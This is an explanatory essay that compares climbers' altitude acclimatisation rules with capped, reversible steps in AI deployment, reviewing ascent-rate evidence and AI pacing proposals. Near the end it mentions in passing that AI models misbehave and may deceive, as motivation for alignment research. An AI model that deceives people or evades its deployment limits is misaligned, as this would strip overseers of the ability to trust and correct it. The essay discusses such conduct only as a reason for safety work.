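# Capped steps and rollback in AI deployment: the comparison with altitude acclimatisation

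## Altitude illness, AI deployment and the argument from one to the other

Altitude illness covers three conditions that people can develop above about 2,500 metres when they climb faster than their bodies adjust. Doctors prevent it mainly by limiting how much height climbers gain each day. Climbers also stop ascending if they feel ill and go down if the illness gets worse. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar decision. As they produce more capable systems, they choose how quickly to deploy them, how much to let them do unsupervised and how many people may use them. A rule like the climbers' would cap each of these increases, halt them at signs of trouble and reverse them if the trouble grew. The case for such a rule depends on why it works for climbers and whether those reasons also hold for AI.

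### Thin air and the three illnesses

Air pressure falls with altitude because there is less air above pressing down. Oxygen makes up about 21% of the air both at sea level and on a summit, as Adhikari, Zimmer and colleagues explain in *Prevention of altitude illness in adults* (2026). But oxygen is driven from the lungs into the blood by its partial pressure, meaning its share of the total pressure, which falls as the total does. At around 3,050 metres, the oxygen pressure of inhaled air is 69% of its value at sea level, according to Hackett and Shlim's *High-Altitude Travel and Altitude Illness* (2026). In someone who arrives there suddenly, blood oxygen saturation can drop to 88–91%.

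At altitude, people breathe more and blood flow to their brains changes. Acclimatisation consists of these adjustments and slower ones that continue for weeks or months. The part that matters most to a traveller takes three to five days. Altitude illness can develop during those days but not afterwards, unless the traveller goes higher.

Acute mountain sickness (AMS), the common form of altitude illness, feels like a hangover, with a headache and nausea, fatigue or dizziness. It usually begins 2 to 12 hours after arrival and clears within two days if the person climbs no further. *High-altitude illnesses* (Burtscher, Hefti and Pichler Hefti, 2021) reports that rates in the Alps rise steeply with height, from 7% at 2,200 metres to 38% at 3,500 metres and 52% at 4,559 metres.

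High-altitude cerebral oedema (HACE) is a swelling of the brain. The sufferer staggers, becomes confused and drowsy, and without treatment or descent is likely to be in a coma within 12 to 24 hours of first staggering. It is rare. Burtscher and colleagues cite a rate of 1% among trekkers in Nepal at 4,243 to 5,500 metres, and 0.28% among 14,000 railway workers who travelled from lowland China to Tibet. Many doctors regard HACE as the end stage of AMS, but whether and why AMS turns into HACE is unknown.

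In high-altitude pulmonary oedema (HAPE), the lungs fail. Low oxygen tightens the blood vessels there, which raises the pressure inside them and makes fluid leak into the air sacs. Patients become breathless on mild effort and then at rest, often with pink froth. Hackett and Shlim estimate that HAPE affects roughly one in 10,000 skiers in Colorado and up to one in 100 travellers above 4,300 metres. According to StatPearls' *EMS High-Altitude Field Prophylaxis And Treatment*, a reference text for emergency crews, it kills about half of those who go untreated and causes more deaths than any other altitude illness.

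### The climber's rule

The Wilderness Medical Society, whose guidelines most travel doctors follow, advises people above 3,000 metres to cap the increase in their sleeping altitude at 500 metres a night, and to add an extra night for every 1,000 metres gained. Some guidelines give a range for the nightly cap that starts at 300 metres. The cap applies to sleeping altitude because blood oxygen is lowest during sleep, and a day trip with an evening return is much less of a strain. Someone who sleeps at 3,200 metres one night and 4,000 the next therefore has an ascent rate of 800 metres a day, however high they climbed in between.

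Adhikari and colleagues work through a Kilimanjaro itinerary that shows the cap applies to each night's gain, not the average. Over six nights the trekker gains 395, 720, 390, 90, 50 and 625 metres. The average is about 380 metres, well under the limit, but they class the trip as high risk because two of the gains exceed 500 metres and the schedule has no extra day for acclimatisation.

The other two parts concern symptoms. A climber with any symptom of altitude illness, however minor, should not sleep at a higher altitude. A climber whose symptoms get worse despite rest or treatment should go down. For severe AMS, HACE or HAPE, Adhikari and colleagues advise going down at once.

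These two parts matter a good deal because, as Hackett and Shlim concede, the recommended pace is too fast for some travellers and too slow for others. Even on standard schedules, they write, nearly 30% of trekkers on routes such as Everest base camp may fall ill at the higher elevations. They don't regard that as a failure, because the aim is to prevent severe illness, evacuation and death, and a mild headache along the way is acceptable. Omidi, Hawley and colleagues (2025), in *What Is New in Altitude- and Cold-Related Illnesses of Travel*, report that the society's 2024 guideline bases descent on high-quality evidence and gradual ascent on only moderate-quality evidence.

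### How an AI system reaches its users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer trains it in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The result is a very large file of numbers called the model's weights.

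The company's own staff normally use a new model first, to write code and run experiments, including experiments towards its successor. Public release comes later, when the company either runs the model on its own computers and sells access or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Many models now also work as agents, carrying out long tasks by running commands, browsing websites and sending messages. An agent's permissions determine which files and accounts it can reach and which actions need a person's approval.

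A step can therefore be an increase in what a system is able to do (capability), in what it may do unsupervised (autonomy) or in how many people and systems it reaches (exposure). A company can take any of these steps without the others. For example, it can give last year's model access to the payroll system, or build a better model without releasing it.

Gradual rollout is an established idea in AI, with versions that match these different steps. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as releasing a system in parts over a set period and using the time between stages to watch for misuse and study possible harms. The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 in four increasingly capable sizes over nine months. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) covers two other routes, starting with a subset of users and automating decisions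 in phases. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) advises beginning with a few selected businesses on a hosted service, where the provider can update or shut down every copy.

The scheme closest in form to the climber's rule is *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems that is designed to make promotion slow and demotion quick. It has four tiers of autonomy, the lowest of which is assistance with human work. A system should spend at least three cycles of work on the first tier before promotion, five on the second and eight on the third, with an error rate below a threshold. A critical error leads to immediate demotion, and any member of the team can order a demotion without formal approval.

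### Has anyone made the comparison?

The economist Gan makes part of this comparison in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which analyses that year's proposals to pace AI development. In Gan's version, capability is altitude, and knowledge of how to make AI safe is the climber's acclimatisation. It builds up over time and protects at every greater height. "Climb 500 metres a day" stands for rules that fix how a company divides its computing power, because such rules make the dates certain but leave the danger uncertain. Gan calls the climb a reading aid and bases no conclusion on it. Gan's version has no counterpart for symptoms or descent, two of the three parts of the climber's rule.

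Astral Codex Ten's 2023 post *davidson on takeoff speeds* includes the joke that the face of Everest is gradual and continuous, but you still would not want to ski down it. The post concerns a forecast in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years. Progress can come in small increments and still be frighteningly fast. A cap on the size of each step therefore does little without a limit on how often the steps come.

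### When an analogy carries over

An argument from analogy starts with two domains, a source and a target, that are known to be alike in some respects. It concludes that a further feature of the source is plausibly true of the target too. Here the source is ascent to altitude, the target is AI deployment, and the further feature is that capped steps with a rule for stopping and going back prevent the worst outcomes.

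An argument from analogy needs similarities that are relevant to its conclusion, and adding irrelevant ones does not strengthen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this similarity gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

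Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, gave the standard account of what is missing. In a 1966 book she distinguished an analogy's horizontal relations, the likenesses between the two domains, from its vertical relations, which connect things within each domain. She held that a conclusion transfers only if the vertical relations in the source are causal and there is no compelling reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate in the target. An analogy also fails if the target lacks something essential to the source. For example, physicists once reasoned about heat as though it were a fluid, but in Hesse's view that analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

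Her causal condition is probably too strict as a general law. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve other properties with the electricity in his laboratory, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. Paul Bartha's later, looser account requires a clear connection in the source between the known likenesses and the feature to be carried over, plus some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. The argument fails if there is a critical disanalogy, meaning that the target is known to lack something the connection depends on.

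The two accounts require the same analysis of the altitude rule, because the connection between the rule and climbers' safety is causal and fairly well understood. The analysis involves setting out each step in the explanation of why the rule protects climbers and checking whether that step also holds for AI. Even if every step did, this would show only that the rule is a serious candidate for AI deployment. Any stronger conclusion would need evidence about AI itself.

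### The argument in five premises

Written out, the reasons look like this:

1. The danger comes from rising faster than something can adapt.
2. Time spent at one level produces that adaptation.
3. There is a unit for the size of a step that tracks the danger.
4. Trouble shows early, in signs worth acting on.
5. Going back down undoes the harm.

Climbing faster to the same height raises the risk of HAPE. Burtscher and colleagues report that it affects 0.2% of people who take four days to reach 4,500 metres, and 6% of those who take one or two. Height also matters, since acclimatisation above 8,000 metres seems to be impossible and no schedule makes it safe to live there. Some AI capabilities could likewise be unsafe however slowly they are deployed. The case for the first premise in AI is that society needs time to prepare, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends staged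 release for this reason.

The comparison is awkward on pace, because thin air weakens climbers and slows them down, whereas AI models help to build their successors. Gan represents the result as research that speeds up with capability. An AI company that carries on as before will tend to progress faster as its models become more capable.

The comparison is weakest at its second premise. A body acclimatises automatically, whereas the benefit of delaying a model's release by a month depends on what people do with the month. Gan's model splits the danger in two. One part builds up for every month that a model of a given capability is in the world, and the other comes with each gain in capability, however slowly it arrives. Slowing down does not by itself reduce either part, and it adds months of the first. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a rule that slows every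 step by reserving computing power for customers and safety research raises the chance by about 5 percentage points if the safety research achieves nothing. Even then, a year's pause at the very start lowers the chance by nearly 5 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes more quickly through the most dangerous levels. Acclimatisation has no equivalent of this effect. These numbers depend on the scenario, but the general point that the value of waiting depends on what the time produces is less sensitive to it.

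Metres are a good unit for limiting ascent because height largely determines air pressure, and anyone can read height off a map. In AI deployment, test scores, permissions and user numbers can also be counted, but no physical law relates any of them to harm.

Hackett and Shlim write that symptoms come on slowly and predictably enough that nobody need die of altitude illness unless they are trapped where they can neither descend nor get treatment. But Burtscher and Burtscher (2026) point out in *Managing acute altitude illness* that there is no objective biomarker for predicting or diagnosing AMS, or for the early stages of HACE and HAPE. The rule therefore relies on climbers noticing that they feel ill and admitting it, even with the summit in view. A company with a rival close behind has a similar motive to explain away a warning.

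Going down works because it removes the cause of the illness. More oxygen reaches the blood, and AMS improves rapidly within about 300 metres of descent. An AI company can withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot undo what people have already done with it, and it cannot recall weights once they are published. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

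The premises can fail separately, and each failure weakens a different part of the rule. Without early signs, the cap alone has to protect everyone, so it must suit the most susceptible case instead of the average one. If harm is irreversible, only warnings that precede it are useful. If nothing adapts during the wait, the altitude argument no longer supports a cap, although a different argument may remain. Releasing to a hundred users instead of a hundred million still exposes fewer people to an undiscovered fault, whereas a climber cannot expose only part of the body to altitude.

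## The evidence for a maximum ascent rate

A cap on the metres gained each night implies that slower ascent is safer, that the danger rises sharply above a particular rate, and that the guideline sets the cap at that rate. There is good evidence that slower ascent is safer, but the evidence for a sharp rise is thin. The usual caps of 300 and 500 metres are based more on one trekking route in Nepal and on expert judgement than on any measurement of the rate at which danger begins.

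### Where 300 metres came from

Hackett, Rennie and Levine surveyed trekkers on the route to Everest base camp in 1975 because tourists were going to high altitude in fast-growing numbers and nobody knew how many developed acute mountain sickness (AMS). *The incidence, importance, and prophylaxis of acute mountain sickness* (1976) reports that they found AMS in 53% of the trekkers at 4,243 metres.

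Trekkers on the route then began to receive information about the illness. They were advised to climb slowly and to stay two consecutive nights at the same altitude at two points between 2,800 and 5,400 metres. In the International Society for Mountain Medicine's *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (1999), the physician David Murdoch traces the 300-metre rule to this advice, though he calls the rule's origin obscure. Trekkers who followed the advice would usually sleep at 2,800 metres, then spend two nights at 3,440, one at 3,867, two at 4,243 and one at 4,930. This itinerary, which apparently gave rise to the rule, averages 355 metres a day and includes single gains of 640 and 687 metres, so it would break a nightly cap of 300 metres or even 500.

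By 1977 more trekkers were stopping for two nights at 4,243 metres. A second survey that year found AMS in 43%, and helicopter evacuations had fallen from 15 to one. It is hard to know how much of this was due to slower ascent, because the comparison is between different years, with no control group, and the 1977 trekkers also knew more about the illness. Some of them may have turned back sooner instead of climbing more slowly, which would help explain why evacuations fell much more than AMS did.

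The Himalayan Rescue Association promoted the rule that above 3,000 metres, sleeping altitude should increase by an average of no more than 300 metres a day, with a rest day every two or three days. Trekking agencies adopted the rule, and guidebooks and medical texts repeated it. When Murdoch reviewed the subject in 1999, nobody had directly tested whether it worked.

### From 300 metres to 500

Many organisations still use the lower figure. The British Mountaineering Council tells climbers to raise their sleeping altitude by no more than 300 metres a day, with a rest day every third day. According to *Mechanism, prevention and treatment of cognitive impairment caused by high altitude exposure*, the Himalayan Rescue Association recommends 300 metres a day, with a rest day for every 600 to 900 metres gained. *Altitude Exposure recommendations for Inducing Acclimatisation* (2010), by US Army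 researchers, cites a range of 300 to 600 metres a day.

The Wilderness Medical Society's limit is 500 metres a day. In the previous edition of its guidelines, *Wilderness Medical Society Practice Guidelines for the Prevention and Treatment*, Luks, Auerbach and colleagues (2019) paired that limit with a rest day every three to four days, but cited no particular study for the 500-metre figure. Practicality probably had a lot to do with the choice. Murdoch had already noted that people found 300 metres too conservative for mountains without villages at convenient heights. He suggested averaging less than 400 metres a day for the first few days above 3,000 metres, and suspected that 600 would be safe, though no one had tested it adequately. Bartsch and Swenson (2013) cite a retrospective study in which climbing 625 metres a day or more above 2,000 metres was a major risk factor for AMS. A limit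 of 500 metres is consistent with these figures but cannot be derived from any of them.

The move from 300 to 500 metres is also smaller than it looks. Murdoch treats 300 metres as an average for the whole trek, including rest days, while the society's 500 is a ceiling for any single night. Two gains of 500 metres followed by an extra night average 333 metres a day. The BMC's rule is far stricter than either because it makes 300 metres the nightly ceiling and adds rest days. Moving camp from 3,000 to 5,000 metres takes about five nights under the society's rule, seven at an average of 300 metres, and ten under the BMC's.

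Where the terrain forces a larger ascent in one day, Luks and colleagues advise extra nights before or after it, so that the average over the trip stays below 500 metres a day.

The society rates the evidence for gradual ascent as moderate. Most of it comes from looking back at people who had already climbed. In 2019 Luks and colleagues knew of only two studies of AMS that had followed climbers from the start, and none of HAPE, although faster climbers clearly get HAPE more often. Omidi and colleagues report that the 2024 edition still grades the evidence as moderate for both AMS and HAPE. It rates the evidence for staged ascent (stopping for some days at an intermediate altitude) as low-quality.

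The drug acetazolamide, which speeds acclimatisation, has a better grade than the cap. Adhikari and colleagues cite a 2017 review of trials in which it cut the risk of AMS by about half. The grades may differ because a drug is easier to test than an ascent rate. Researchers can give half of a trekking party a placebo without changing the itinerary, but giving half of the party a slower itinerary is much harder.

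### Why sleeping altitude counts

These limits apply to sleeping altitude partly because blood oxygen is low during sleep. Irregular breathing at night is also common above 4,000 metres, as Kelly, Saxena and Kelly (2025) note in *Degree of Hypoxia and Physiological Differences Between Fast and Slow Ascents*. The other reason is that AMS usually takes hours to appear. Someone who crosses a high pass at noon and comes down by evening has often left before it starts, but a night in camp is long enough for it to develop. The BMC therefore lets climbers go more than 300 metres higher during the day, to cross a pass or attempt a summit, as long as they come down before sleeping.

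The exemption for daytime climbing has limits. On the last stage of the Kilimanjaro itinerary that Adhikari and colleagues analyse, the trekker leaves a camp at 4,660 metres, climbs 1,235 metres to the summit and sleeps that night at 3,105 metres. They class the day as high risk even though the trekker sleeps lower than the night before, because the climb is long and strenuous and the descent comes only after several hours. Nischal Bajracharya, a co-author of the paper, fell ill on this stage. He felt well when he left camp, had a severe headache by about 5,000 metres, and began to recover within half an hour of turning back.

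Sleeping altitude is best understood as a convenient proxy for exposure, which depends on both altitude and time spent there. It works on an ordinary trek because people spend most of their time at a new altitude in camp. Luks and colleagues write cautiously that sleeping altitude "is considered more important" than the day's high point, and they cite no study comparing the two.

### Faster and slower ascents compared

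Murdoch collected three comparisons between people who reached the same height at different speeds.

| Destination | Slower ascent | AMS | Faster ascent | AMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pheriche, Nepal (4,243 m) | Walked from 1,300 m in 14–18 days | 31–42% | Flew to 2,800 m, then walked for 4–6 days | 49–60% |
| Hotel Everest View, Nepal (3,860 m) | Walked from 2,800 m in 3–4 days | 61% | Flew straight there from Kathmandu | 84% |
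| Indian soldiers at 3,500 m | Came by road in 4 days | 51% | Flew there in an hour | 84% |

The faster group did worse in all three comparisons. The soldiers are the most persuasive case because they are fairly alike and presumably don't choose their transport, whereas tourists who fly in may differ from those who walk. But two of the three comparisons are between several days of travel and a flight to the final altitude, a difference too large to test a limit of 300 or 500 metres a day. The slower groups also did badly. The guests who walked up to the hotel climbed 265 to 353 metres a day, close to the traditional rule, and 61% of them still had AMS.

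A larger analysis, *Flying to high-altitude destinations* (Burtscher, Swenson and colleagues, 2023), supports this. It combined 12 studies covering 11,021 people. Among those who walked, or mixed walking with cars and planes, the share with AMS rose by about two percentage points for every 100 metres of destination altitude. Among those who mainly flew, it rose 4.5 times as steeply. That ratio is uncertain because the line for flyers is based on just five studies, all at destinations between 3,350 and 3,740 metres, and the studies took place in different countries with different kinds of traveller. The higher rate of illness after flying is better supported than the exact slope.

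Randomised trials of ascent rate are rare. In *Effect of ascent protocol on acute mountain sickness and success*, Bloch, Turk and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned 34 mountaineers to climb Muztagh Ata, a 7,546-metre peak in western China, in either 15 or 19 days. The 16 on the slower schedule had lower average symptom scores at all three camps and on the summit. The slower group averaged 0.06 at the first camp, at 5,533 metres, and 0.53 on the summit, compared with 0.17 and 0.69 for the faster group.

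More of the slower climbers also reached the highest camp, at 6,865 metres, without AMS. Their odds of doing so were 9.5 times as high, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.02 to 89, so the true advantage could be almost nothing or very large. Bad weather also forced departures from the planned schedules, which the analysis had to allow for. Still, this is the best-designed test of pace, and its results favour the slower climbers. Because it compared two complete schedules, it can't be used to determine how much altitude is safe to gain in any one night.

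Kelly and colleagues report the most extreme contrast, between 13 people who took eight days to walk from 2,300 metres to Everest base camp, at 5,300 metres, and seven who climbed Kilimanjaro in four days without a rest day. None of the Everest group developed AMS. On Kilimanjaro, three of the seven had it at 4,300 metres, and all seven had it by 5,300 metres. Median blood oxygen saturation at 5,300 metres was 78% in the slower group and 71% in the faster one.

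The climbers were not randomised, and the two groups climbed different mountains six years apart. The same physician recorded symptoms on both treks and knew which was the fast one. Zero cases of AMS among 13 people is also compatible with a true rate of up to about a quarter, and Kelly and colleagues cite a study that found AMS in 42% of trekkers to Everest base camp. But all seven Kilimanjaro climbers took acetazolamide, against five of the 13 on Everest, which should have reduced the difference in AMS between the groups. The slower group averaged about 500 metres a day, so its results do not show that a limit of 300 metres a day is necessary.

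Small differences in pace may not matter much at moderate heights. Kelly and colleagues describe an earlier study in which groups took either three or four days to reach 3,350 metres. The faster group fell ill earlier, but acute mountain sickness (AMS) was no more common overall in that group than in the slower one.

### The study in which the slower group did worse

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics in the prevalence and clinical manifestations of acute mountain sickness*, followed 770 healthy young men from lowland China to Tibet. 424 flew from Chengdu (500 metres) to Lhasa (3,650 metres), and 346 went by bus. After two days in Lhasa, everyone who continued took a bus to 4,400 metres. The men rated their symptoms 12 to 24 hours after arriving at each altitude, using the Lake Louise score, the standard questionnaire for AMS. To make the groups comparable, Zhao and colleagues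 matched 272 flyers with 272 bus passengers on age, weight, smoking and similar characteristics.

| | Flew to Lhasa | Took the bus to Lhasa |
|---|---|---|
| Journey from 500 m to 3,650 m | About 3 hours | Up to 2 days, in stages |
| AMS at 3,650 m | 32.4% | 23.2% |
| Average blood oxygen saturation at 3,650 m | 89.3% | 91.7% |
| Stay at 3,650 m | 2 days | 2 days |
| AMS at 4,400 m | 32.4% | 42.3% |
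| Average blood oxygen saturation at 4,400 m | 87.3% | 85.0% |

These figures use the current version of the questionnaire, and the older version gives the same pattern. In the unmatched data, after adjustment for other differences, flying raised the odds of AMS by about half at 3,650 metres and lowered them by more than a third at 4,400 metres. Self-reporting alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the difference in blood oxygen between the groups also reversed.

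Zhao and colleagues suggest that a sudden early exposure, followed by a rest, may prompt the body to adapt more strongly. They did not test this, and they concede that the mechanism is unclear. In their limitations, they note that the flyers may instead have benefited from having longer to acclimatise. If so, the study supports acclimatisation and is only weak evidence against slow ascent. But this explanation is hard to reconcile with their report that both groups spent two days in Lhasa, and the paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

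Selection could also have affected the result. The study excluded anyone with HACE or HAPE who needed emergency treatment, and if flying caused more of those cases, the exclusion made flying look safer than it was. Another 53 men refused to go higher or left their questionnaires incomplete. These losses probably don't explain the result. The bus group lost 9% of its members and the flyers 5%, so if the missing men were mostly the sick ones, the bus group's true rate of AMS at 4,400 metres was even higher. The bigger weakness is that the study didn't randomly assign the men to plane or bus, and matching can correct only for recorded characteristics.

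Neither group in this study followed the climber's rule, so the study compares a fast ascent with a very fast one. The bus passengers gained 3,150 metres in at most two days, and everyone then gained 750 metres in a single day.

It also fits with other research in which a short stop on the way up gives unreliable protection. Luks and colleagues cite two studies in which six or seven days at roughly 2,200 to 3,000 metres reduced AMS on a later ascent to 4,300 metres. For shorter stays, Zhao and colleagues cite one study in which two days at an intermediate altitude helped, and another in which two days at 3,000 metres protected people who went on to 4,300 metres but two days at 2,500 or 3,500 metres did not. It is hard to see why 3,000 metres would work when the heights on either side fail, and chance seems at least as likely as a real effect.

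### Is there a threshold?

Murdoch's own study comes closest to a direct test of the 300-metre rule. He reviewed the records of 283 trekkers who had noted their symptoms and sleeping places in the Everest region between 1991 and 1993. None was taking acetazolamide, and 57% developed AMS. Among trekkers who spent at least six days above 2,800 metres, 55% of those who kept to the rule became ill, compared with 61% of those who climbed faster. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 21 percentage points in the rule's favour to 10 points against it. Rest days made no visible difference either, as 57% of trekkers who took them developed AMS, compared with 55% of those who didn't.

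This comparison probably understates the value of a slow pace, because trekkers who feel ill tend to slow down, and some of them then count as slow climbers. Murdoch therefore also calculated how fast people climbed before their symptoms began. They averaged 438 metres a day, against 320 over the whole trek for those who stayed well. This second comparison overstates the value of a slow pace, because everyone on the route climbs 640 metres on the first day, to the village of Namche, and the average for the 28 people who fell ill that day includes only that climb.

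His best comparison is day by day and excludes those 28. By the fourth day, trekkers averaging more than 400 metres a day were four times as likely to have developed AMS as those averaging less than 300 (confidence interval 1.2 to 12.7). By the fifth day the ratio was 2.6. So pace matters within the range that ordinary trekkers choose, as well as between walking and flying.

The evidence doesn't establish whether the risk jumps at a particular rate of ascent. Murdoch writes that AMS seems to increase steeply beyond 400 metres a day, but also that the relationship looks roughly linear once he adds people who flew to altitude. A linear relationship has no threshold. His data can't show which description is right, because he sorted the trekkers into only three bands of speed and few of them exceeded 500 metres a day. The 625 metres that Bartsch and Swenson cite doesn't establish a threshold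 either. It separates two groups in an analysis, and the groups could differ even if risk rose smoothly with ascent rate.

Research on the height reached, rather than the speed of ascent, hasn't found a jump either. The 2023 review by Burtscher and colleagues describes an analysis of 308 people who ascended within two hours to real or simulated altitudes between 2,000 and 4,500 metres. The share with AMS rose almost linearly with altitude, from under 10% to over 80%.

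A cap can still be useful without a threshold, just as a road can have a sensible speed limit even though nothing special happens one kilometre an hour above it. But whoever sets the cap has to decide how much illness is acceptable in exchange for a shorter trip. Murdoch wrote that any recommendation first needs a definition of unacceptable risk, and that people might tolerate a fair amount of acute mountain sickness if high-altitude cerebral and pulmonary oedema stayed rare.

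The studies of pace are least informative about HACE and HAPE. The rule is meant to prevent deaths, but almost all of the studies count cases of AMS, which is common enough to measure in a few dozen people. HAPE is far more common among fast climbers, so a slower pace very likely protects against it. But Murdoch points out that nobody had directly tested whether measures that reduce AMS reduce HACE and HAPE to the same degree. The drop in evacuations between 1975 and 1977 hints that such measures might reduce HACE and HAPE by more.

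### One number for different people

In Kelly and colleagues' study, the 13 trekkers in the slower group all followed the same schedule to the same height. At 5,300 metres, their blood oxygen saturation ranged from 53% to 86%. The lowest reading in the faster group was 52%, so the worst-adapted trekkers in the two groups were about equally short of oxygen.

Susceptibility to HAPE varies even more. Adhikari and colleagues describe a 1991 trial in which mountaineers with a history of HAPE climbed to 4,559 metres. Seven of the 11 who took a placebo developed it again, compared with about 6% of people in general who climb that high in a day or two.

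Doctors can predict some of this variation. Bartsch and Swenson list a history of AMS and having spent fewer than five days above 3,000 metres in the previous two months as major risk factors. Physical fitness gives no protection. In the experience of Adhikari and colleagues, fit young travellers may be at greater risk because they can climb faster and take fewer extra days. The evidence on age and sex is inconsistent. In the 2023 review by Burtscher and colleagues, young people and women appeared to get AMS more often, while Kelly and colleagues found no link with either.

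The BMC tells climbers there is "no hard and fast rule" because people differ so much. One person may need to keep to 300 metres a day, while another can manage 500 or more. A cap low enough to protect the most susceptible people would rule out most commercial treks, and any ordinary schedule may be too fast for some people with a history of HAPE.

The Wilderness Medical Society keeps one cap for everybody and adjusts the other precautions to the person. It classes travellers who have had HACE or HAPE as high risk, however gentle the itinerary, and says they should be considered for preventive drugs. Adhikari and colleagues advise doctors to assume that people who have never been to altitude may develop some degree of illness.

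A new AI model is in a similar position to those first-time travellers. But doctors could settle on a workable ascent rate for climbers because thousands of people with similar bodies walk the same trails each year, and even then a study of 283 of them left the 300-metre rule unproven. Developers release only a few frontier models at a time, and each differs from the last in ways that nobody fully understands. A developer could reasonably conclude from mountain medicine that smaller steps are safer, but would have far less evidence for choosing their size.

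Murdoch was reluctant to drop the 300-metre rule in Nepal, where trekking companies had built good itineraries around it and a change might cause more problems than it solved. But he thought that doctors should put more emphasis on teaching travellers to recognise symptoms than on rigid ascent rates, and that every itinerary should have spare days for people who need to stop.

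## What adapts during the wait

Acclimatisation requires little besides time. A climber who spends two nights at the same altitude adjusts while eating, resting and sleeping, through a sequence of changes that physiologists have timed. A similar wait in AI deployment is useful only if something improves during it, and most of the things that could improve will do so only if people work on them.

### How the body adjusts

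Breathing changes first. Sensors in the neck, the carotid bodies, detect low oxygen in the blood and immediately trigger faster, deeper breaths. Heavy breathing also removes carbon dioxide, which makes the blood more alkaline, and a second set of sensors, in the brainstem, soon responds by limiting the increase in breathing.

The kidneys take days to release this brake by passing bicarbonate, an alkali, into the urine. *Early acclimatization to high altitude* followed 12 adults who travelled to an observatory at 3,100 metres in Austria. They breathed harder and passed more urine straight away, but after 24 hours the bicarbonate in their blood had fallen only slightly. By 44 hours it had fallen clearly, and the acidity of the blood had begun to change.

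Meanwhile the body becomes more sensitive to low oxygen. Burtscher, Kleinsasser and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermittent hypoxia interventions for inducing ventilatory acclimatization to high altitude?* that the breathing response may more than double during a continuous stay at about 4,000 metres. Most of the increase comes in the first 24 hours, and the rest over the next two weeks. They estimate that breathing takes six to ten days to adjust fully, somewhat longer than the three to five days that matter most to travellers.

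The blood changes more slowly. It loses water in the first few days, which concentrates its haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. Making more haemoglobin takes longer, and physiologists traditionally allowed several weeks for it. Ryan, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2014), in *AltitudeOmics*, measured total haemoglobin in 21 young adults who spent 16 days at altitude in Bolivia, most of them at 5,260 metres. On average, it was no higher on the first day, 3.7% higher on the seventh and 7.6% higher on the sixteenth. Individual results varied widely, and some of the volunteers probably gained nothing in the first week. New red cells matter on long expeditions but come too late to help in a traveller's first few days.

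All of these adaptations fade quickly after descent. Ryan and colleagues' volunteers lost almost all their gain in haemoglobin within seven days of descending to 1,525 metres. In one study that Burtscher and colleagues cite, the breathing response returned to its starting level after four days at sea level.

### Why climbers can go by the calendar

Altitude and time together predict fairly well who will fall ill. Beidleman, Fulco and colleagues (2019), in *New metric of hypoxic dose predicts altitude acclimatization status*, pooled nine US Army studies in which 188 volunteers reached 4,000 metres on 13 different schedules. For each stage of the journey they multiplied the height above 1,200 metres, in kilometres, by the number of days spent there. They then added up the stages and compared the total with who had AMS after a day at 4,000 metres. Each extra kilometre-day cut the odds of AMS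 by 41%. With A as the total, the formula is:

Probability of AMS = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.188 − 0.5335 × A))

Someone who goes straight to 4,000 metres has a total of about 3 after the first day there, which gives a 64% chance of AMS. Two days at 2,700 metres on the way up would add another 3 and lower the chance to 27%, and four days would lower it to 7%. The formula classified 80% of the volunteers correctly. It predicts a steady fall in risk as the stop gets longer, whereas short stops have protected people in some studies and not in others. Even so, it shows that waiting has a measurable and roughly predictable benefit.

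Climbers also use a schedule because they have no good way to tell when they have acclimatised enough. Different parts of the body adjust over different periods, as *Prolonged Sojourn at Very High Altitude Decreases Sea-Level Anaerobic Performance* points out, which makes overall progress hard to judge. Guidelines set ascent rates for this reason.

The body adapts only within a range of altitudes, and too little altitude produces no adaptation. Burtscher and colleagues cite an experiment in which 14 days of brief sessions in mildly thin air left the breathing response unchanged, while sessions in much thinner air raised it by 96%.

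Acclimatisation also has a ceiling, which Hackett and Shlim put at about 5,200 metres. Above 5,500 metres, according to *High-altitude medicine*, the body eventually deteriorates faster than it acclimatises, and nobody lives there permanently. The highest town, La Rinconada in Peru, is at 5,100 metres and has around 30,000 inhabitants. *The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* also describes an abandoned Chilean settlement at 5,340 metres, whose miners climbed to work each day and came back down to sleep.

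The altitude seems to harm even people who live just below the ceiling. *Excessive Erythrocytosis and Chronic Mountain Sickness in Dwellers of the Highest City* found far too many red blood cells in 44% of the La Rinconada residents it studied. Yet the affected residents reported few symptoms, so the excess may help make life there tolerable. Mountaineers go much higher, but only on visits, and they get weaker the longer they stay.

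### What could adapt to AI

The first candidate for what adapts is alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made it central to his case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026. He writes that the question about any slowdown was always what to do with the extra time. In 2023, when others first called for a pause, he thought there was no good answer. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect, and he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A pause then would have been like stopping to acclimatise at 500 metres, where the air is still too thick for the body to start adapting.

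Amodei thinks today's models are capable enough, and misbehave enough, for researchers to learn a great deal from them. He believes the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if slowing down gave companies an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels, and they spent that time on alignment. He also wants time for the public to deliberate about how society should use AI.

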